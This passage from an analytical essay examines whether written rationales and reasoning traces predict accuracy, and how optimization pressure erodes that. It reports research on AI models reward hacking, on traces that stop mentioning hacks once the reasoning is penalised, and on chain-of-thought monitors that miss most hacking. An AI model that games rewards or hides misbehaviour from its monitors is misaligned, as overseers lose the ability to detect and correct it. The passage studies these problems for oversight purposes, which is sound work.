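Human rationales have the same problem. A forecaster may settle on 70% by instinct and then look for supporting arguments, and a politician may write to look firm or reasonable. In the forecasting tournaments, the text alone doesn't show whether the reasons came before the number. Explanation Quality Markers still helped identify the better forecasters, so a text score can be useful without proof that the reasons produced the forecast.

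The readers in the study by Park and colleagues may have been rationalising too. When an explanation was sound, 4% of them reported an error in the reasoning if the verdict matched the benchmark's label, compared with 27% if it didn't. Some of them probably disliked the verdict and then found fault with the argument, though readers may also have some reason to be suspicious of a sound-looking argument for a wrong verdict.

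A trace is more likely to shape the answer than a rationale written afterwards, because the model produces the trace first and can draw on it when answering. A short explanation that a model adds after choosing a label is more like the human case.

Researchers can't restart a person's thinking 50 times from the middle of a sentence, but they could vary when forecasters write down their reasoning. Half could write it before choosing a probability and half afterwards. If the text scores predicted accuracy equally well in both groups, the scores' usefulness would not depend on forecasters writing their reasoning first.

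## What happens to the score when it becomes a target?

Most of the correlations between text and accuracy described so far come from writers who gained nothing by scoring higher. If an employer or a training program starts to reward the score, writers have a reason to change their text, and the correlation may no longer hold. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government uses them for control. Optimization pressure here means any selection, training or incentive that favours texts with a higher score.

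### A feature that stops predicting

Suppose a model ends half of its traces with the sentence "I checked this with a second method." Its answers are right 80% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it, so overall accuracy is 70%. The developer notices the difference and trains the model to always include the sentence.

The model could learn to write the sentence without checking anything, or it could learn to check. For the second case, the table is based on the assumption that the missing checks caused the entire 20-point gap.

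| | Before training | Learns only the sentence | Learns to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the sentence | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| AUROC of the sentence | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score, trusting the sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The last row is for a user who gives an answer an 80% chance of being right if the trace contains the sentence and 60% if it doesn't. If the model has learned only to write the sentence, this user gives every answer 80% and does worse than someone who ignores the trace and always says 70%, for a Brier score of 0.21.

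In both cases, the sentence stops separating right answers from wrong ones, because every trace now has it. But if the model has learned to check, the developer is better off, because the ten-point gain in accuracy matters more than the lost warning sign.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere between the two. If checking would raise the accuracy of the unchecked traces by $c$ percentage points, training the model to check every time gives

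$$\text{accuracy}=70\%+\frac{c}{2}$$

We can't infer $c$ from the original 20-point gap. The model may have checked mainly on easy questions that it would have answered correctly anyway, in which case $c$ could be close to zero. It could even be negative, because checking can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as happened in the perfect-squares problem from *Re²*.

The developer can't use the scores to tell these cases apart, because the sentence appears in every trace either way. The developer could find out by checking some of the answers. In a random sample of 200, an observed accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to rule out 80%.

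### How much pressure each use applies

Flagging answers for review applies the least optimization pressure. The model has already written its trace, and the score doesn't affect later traces, so a correlation measured on similar questions should hold as long as the model stays the same. But if the developer compares two versions of the model and releases the one with fewer flagged answers, the score has helped decide which traces users will see.

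Choosing the best of several attempts applies more. The model itself doesn't change, but the selected traces are unusual ones, and some of them score highly by luck. Suppose that, among attempts at the same question, the score and the quality of the reasoning both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$. The highest-scoring of $n$ attempts then has an expected quality of

$$r\,m_n$$

standard deviations above average, where $m_n$ is the expected score of the best attempt, also in standard deviations. With ten attempts, $m_n$ is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. If $r$ is 0.2, going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the winning score by almost a full standard deviation but the expected quality by only 0.19.

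Even that is optimistic if the score is less informative near the top of its range, as with Explanation Quality Markers, because choosing the best attempt depends entirely on comparing high scores. Selection can still work with a good feature, as Feng and colleagues found using the share of abandoned steps.

Rewarding the score in training puts the most pressure on it, because training changes how the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it helps the answer. The model can usually learn to add a new sentence more easily than it can learn a better method for solving the problem.

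How easily a model can pick up a style without changing its reasoning depends partly on how much control it has over its trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls this control "controllability" and finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase it. Better base models and some architectural changes also help models reason without writing anything down. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

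Developers may not know how much control a model has over its reasoning traces when they release it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any other current model, but Google released it before anyone had built the benchmark that revealed this.

Training for another purpose can also weaken a feature, as happened with trace length when *Re²* trained models to restart bad attempts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to consider how even decisions unrelated to monitoring affect what traces reveal.

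### People who expect to explain themselves

Psychologists have studied a mild form of this pressure by telling people that they would have to justify their judgments. In Tetlock and Kim's (1987) *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, participants read a stranger's answers to 16 questions from a personality test, then described the stranger and predicted the stranger's answers to other questions.

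Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their views wrote more complex descriptions, made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident. The increase in complexity statistically accounted for both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in overconfidence. This is some of the best evidence that complexity can rise under social pressure while judgment also improves. But the complexity may not have caused the improvement, since reading the answers more carefully could have produced both.

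The timing supports that explanation. Participants who learned only after reading the answers that they would have to justify themselves showed no such benefit. They could still have made their descriptions sound more balanced, but it was too late to read more carefully.

How people reason also depends on what they know about their audience. *Accountability*, a review of this research, describes a 1983 study by Tetlock in which people thought in more complex ways when they expected to explain their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know. People who knew that their listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex.

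That result should worry anyone who plans to publish a scoring rule and then reward high scores, because a writer who knows what the scorer wants is in a similar position to someone who knows what the listener believes. The comparison isn't exact, since Tetlock's participants knew the listener's politics but not which style of argument the listener preferred.

Later studies found less benefit. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio had 112 people make clinical predictions. Having to justify them improved confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to accuracy. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that accountability generally didn't help with politically charged questions or ones where chance played a large part, both common in geopolitical forecasting, and that it sometimes made performance worse.

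### Grading forecasters on their reasoning

The Good Judgment Project came closer to rewarding a text score. In its final season, it told some forecasters it would judge them on how well their rationales followed its training checklist. It judged others on accuracy, or on both. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that more than a thousand randomly assigned people took part over ten months. They argue that holding people responsible for outcomes has long-term benefits when conditions keep changing, although earlier research had warned against it.

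Karvetski and colleagues later measured what grading did to the rationales. Using untrained people working alone as the baseline, they estimated the effect of each intervention on length and on standardised accuracy:

| Intervention | Extra words per rationale | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grading on the checklist | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Training in probability | 15.9 | 0.09 |
| Teamwork | 8.5 | 0.18 |

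Grading added the most words and the least accuracy. Even the gain of 0.04 may be too generous, because the estimate pools four seasons and the grading took place only in the last. Among trained forecasters in that season, the averages were:

| Trained forecasters | Rationales graded? | Words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Working alone | Yes | 61.9 | 0.00 |
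| Working alone | Yes, along with accuracy | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| In teams | No | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| In teams | Yes | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| In teams | Yes, along with accuracy | 68.4 | 0.22 |

Forecasters graded only on the checklist wrote over a third more than those whose rationales weren't graded, but were no more accurate. People who worked alone did better when the project also judged them on accuracy, which makes sense, since they couldn't do well just by covering the checklist. However, each of these groups had only 82 to 92 people, and the paper doesn't test the differences between them.

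The features that usually predict accuracy also rose when rationales were graded. At a given length, graded rationales scored slightly higher for comparison classes and dialectical complexity. The extra words raised AutoIC's scores further. By the paper's estimates, 20.6 more words add about 0.12 to dialectical complexity, six times the 0.02 from grading at a given length. Someone who saw only the text scores would have concluded that grading improved people's judgment.

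This case differs from the invented example with the checking sentence because the features still predicted accuracy. Across everyone in that season, the comparison-class score had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy. But grading raised the score without improving accuracy, so an employer who compared a graded forecaster with an ungraded one would overrate the graded one.

Forecasters in the same season could also tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. The ticks had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, less than half that of the score computed from the text. Ticking a box takes no effort, but finding out how often similar events have happened takes some. A text feature probably stays more informative once it becomes a target if producing it requires doing part of the work.

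### Essays written for a machine

Schools and testing companies have used software to score essays since the 1990s, so they faced this problem long before anyone scored a model's trace. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to challenge e-rater, a program that scores essays for the testing company ETS. The experts, who knew how the program worked, wrote essays meant to score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison.

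The experts succeeded to varying degrees, and were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could give wrong scores if used alone in an important exam. The study shows what informed writers can do when they try, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary students do it. Reinforcement learning is closer to the experts' situation than to the students', though, because a model in training gets feedback on a huge number of attempts.

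Having a human reader score essays alongside the program is a reasonable safeguard. It may be less effective for forecasts. Human readers also tended to reward length in forecasts, so a writer could raise both scores by writing more.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Developers can also apply pressure by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

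According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions give an accurate count of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number that the traces mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number they didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who measured hacking by the vocabulary of the traces would have reported an improvement when hacking had actually increased.

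In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the trace probably caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

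The same thing could plausibly happen to hedges. A developer who learns that "might" and "guess" appear more often with wrong answers could penalise those words, and the model could stop using them but make just as many mistakes. It could also become less accurate, as two models did when Hwang and colleagues blocked "wait" and similar words. A penalty during training might have a different effect from a ban applied afterwards, but either could remove something that helps the model reason, along with the warning that its answer may be wrong.

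Google's result also fits earlier research. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites five studies from 2025 and 2026 in which training models against a monitor could make their traces less informative. It also cites a 2026 study in which this happened when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the answer. This suggests that it matters whether the two rewards conflict. A model can satisfy both honestly if better reasoning increases both. But if taking a shortcut raises the reward for the answer and mentioning it lowers the reward for the trace, the model gets the most reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the trace.

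### Leaving the trace alone isn't enough

One response is to reward only the final answer and never score the trace. Yan and Hewitt tested whether this keeps traces informative when the reward for the answer is flawed, by training three open models on three tasks. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from a particular company. The third rewarded code that passed some but not all of its tests.

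For each task they also trained a control model with a correct reward. Another language model then read the traces and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task.

| Task | Hacking, correct reward | Hacking, flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% |
| Comparing answers | 0% | 93% to 100% |
| Programming | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that involved hacking. The traces were mostly still about the task in the prompt, even when the answers did something else. No one had rewarded or penalised any of the reasoning.

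Yan and Hewitt measured how well the monitor could recognise a model with a flawed reward by multiplying the share of that model's traces it flagged by the share of the control model's traces it correctly left unflagged. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.25. The average was 0.17. The monitor rarely flagged anything, which lowers the score sharply, so a result below chance doesn't mean that the traces were misleading.

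In the programming task, the results also varied a lot between training runs with different random seeds. One model averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.27. A monitor or text score that works on a model after one training run could therefore fail after another, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

These experiments are more extreme than most training because the reward directly contradicted the instructions. A slightly wrong reward, such as a test suite that misses a few bugs, would give the model fewer chances to exploit a mismatch. Yan and Hewitt also measured only whether traces revealed one kind of misbehaviour, not whether hedges or abandoned steps still predicted ordinary mistakes.

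The researchers found a partial remedy. They had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favour, based on attempts that had earned different rewards. They added this description to the prompts during training, and the models then discussed the flawed reward openly in their traces. The monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance, but it makes hacking visible without preventing it.

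### Rewarding a better rationale

*CoRA*, a June 2026 study, provides the most encouraging counterevidence. It rewarded models when their confidence matched the quality of their rationales. Afterward, surface features of the text predicted correctness better in some cases, the opposite of what the invented example would suggest.

The reward has three ingredients. $A$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $C$ is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. $Q$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the rationale supports that answer, from a judge model that doesn't know the right one. The judge considers, for example, whether the evidence is relevant and whether the steps lead to the conclusion. With the weights the researchers chose, the reward is

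$$R=A(1+0.2\,T)-0.2\,(1-A)\,C-0.1\max(C-Q,\,0)$$

where $T$ is a score from 0 to 1 that is high when confidence and support are both high and close together.

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1.18 if its support score is 0.9 and 1.04 if its support score is 0.5. A wrong answer with 90% confidence and a support score of 0.9 earns −0.18. With these weights, every right answer earns at least 0.9 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. A persuasive rationale can't make up for a wrong answer, so the reward for the trace rarely conflicts with the reward for being right.

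The researchers trained three open models on 200 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests and evaluated them on 500 others. They then fitted a classifier that predicted correctness from features such as length, number of steps, hedges, words like "therefore", and repetition. These are its AUROC values:

| Test and model | Before training | Reward for right answers only | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
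| MathQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| MathQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| MedQA (medicine), average of three | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.572 |
| OpenBookQA (science), average of three | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.570 |

The rise from 0.592 to 0.741 for Qwen2.5 is by far the largest. About half of it only recovers what was lost by training on right answers alone, which had lowered the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.592. Across all nine combinations of model and test, the average AUROC was 0.61 before training, 0.59 after training on right answers and 0.63 with CoRA. With 500 test questions, gaps of 0.05 can easily arise by chance, and only the gap between CoRA and training on right answers for Qwen2.5 on MathQA is clearly larger than that. That result also needs repeating, since *CoRA* leaves larger training sets and multiple random seeds to future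 work.

The result also doesn't show that surface features stay informative when they are rewarded directly. The researchers rewarded the judge's score and only measured surface features such as hedges and length. Training therefore put no direct pressure on the model to add or remove a "maybe", so those features could still reflect how the attempt had gone. If the reward had counted hedges, the outcome might have been closer to the invented example.

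The judge's score was a target, and on one test it rose much faster than accuracy. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on MedQA, with an independent judge that took no part in the training:

| | Reward for right answers only | CoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Support score for the rationale | 82.6% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Gap between confidence and support | 16.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Calibration error | 43.3 points | 42.2 points |

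The support score rose by 12 points and accuracy by 1. Two other judges found smaller increases in support, of 7 and 9 points. The training succeeded by its own measure, since the model's confidence now matched the support score for its rationales, but both were about 40 points higher than its accuracy. The model closed the gap between confidence and support mainly by writing rationales that scored better, and its confidence barely fell.

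The formula helps explain how this could happen. Training compares eight attempts at the same question. If some are right and some wrong, correctness dominates the comparison. If all eight are wrong, as must often happen on a test where the model fails almost half the time, their rewards differ only because of confidence and support. The model can then get a higher reward by being less sure or by making a better case for the wrong answer. At 90% confidence, increasing a wrong answer's support score from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward from −0.22 to −0.18.

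A better-supported rationale may still be useful, because a doctor can more easily check an argument that cites relevant facts, even if its conclusion is wrong just as often. But a doctor who treated the support score as the chance of a right answer would be badly misled. On MathQA, where the judge could check calculations, the mismatch was smaller: the same model's support score rose by 6 points and its accuracy by 1.6. Rewarding a rationale is probably safer when the judge can verify the steps than when it can only assess whether they sound well supported.
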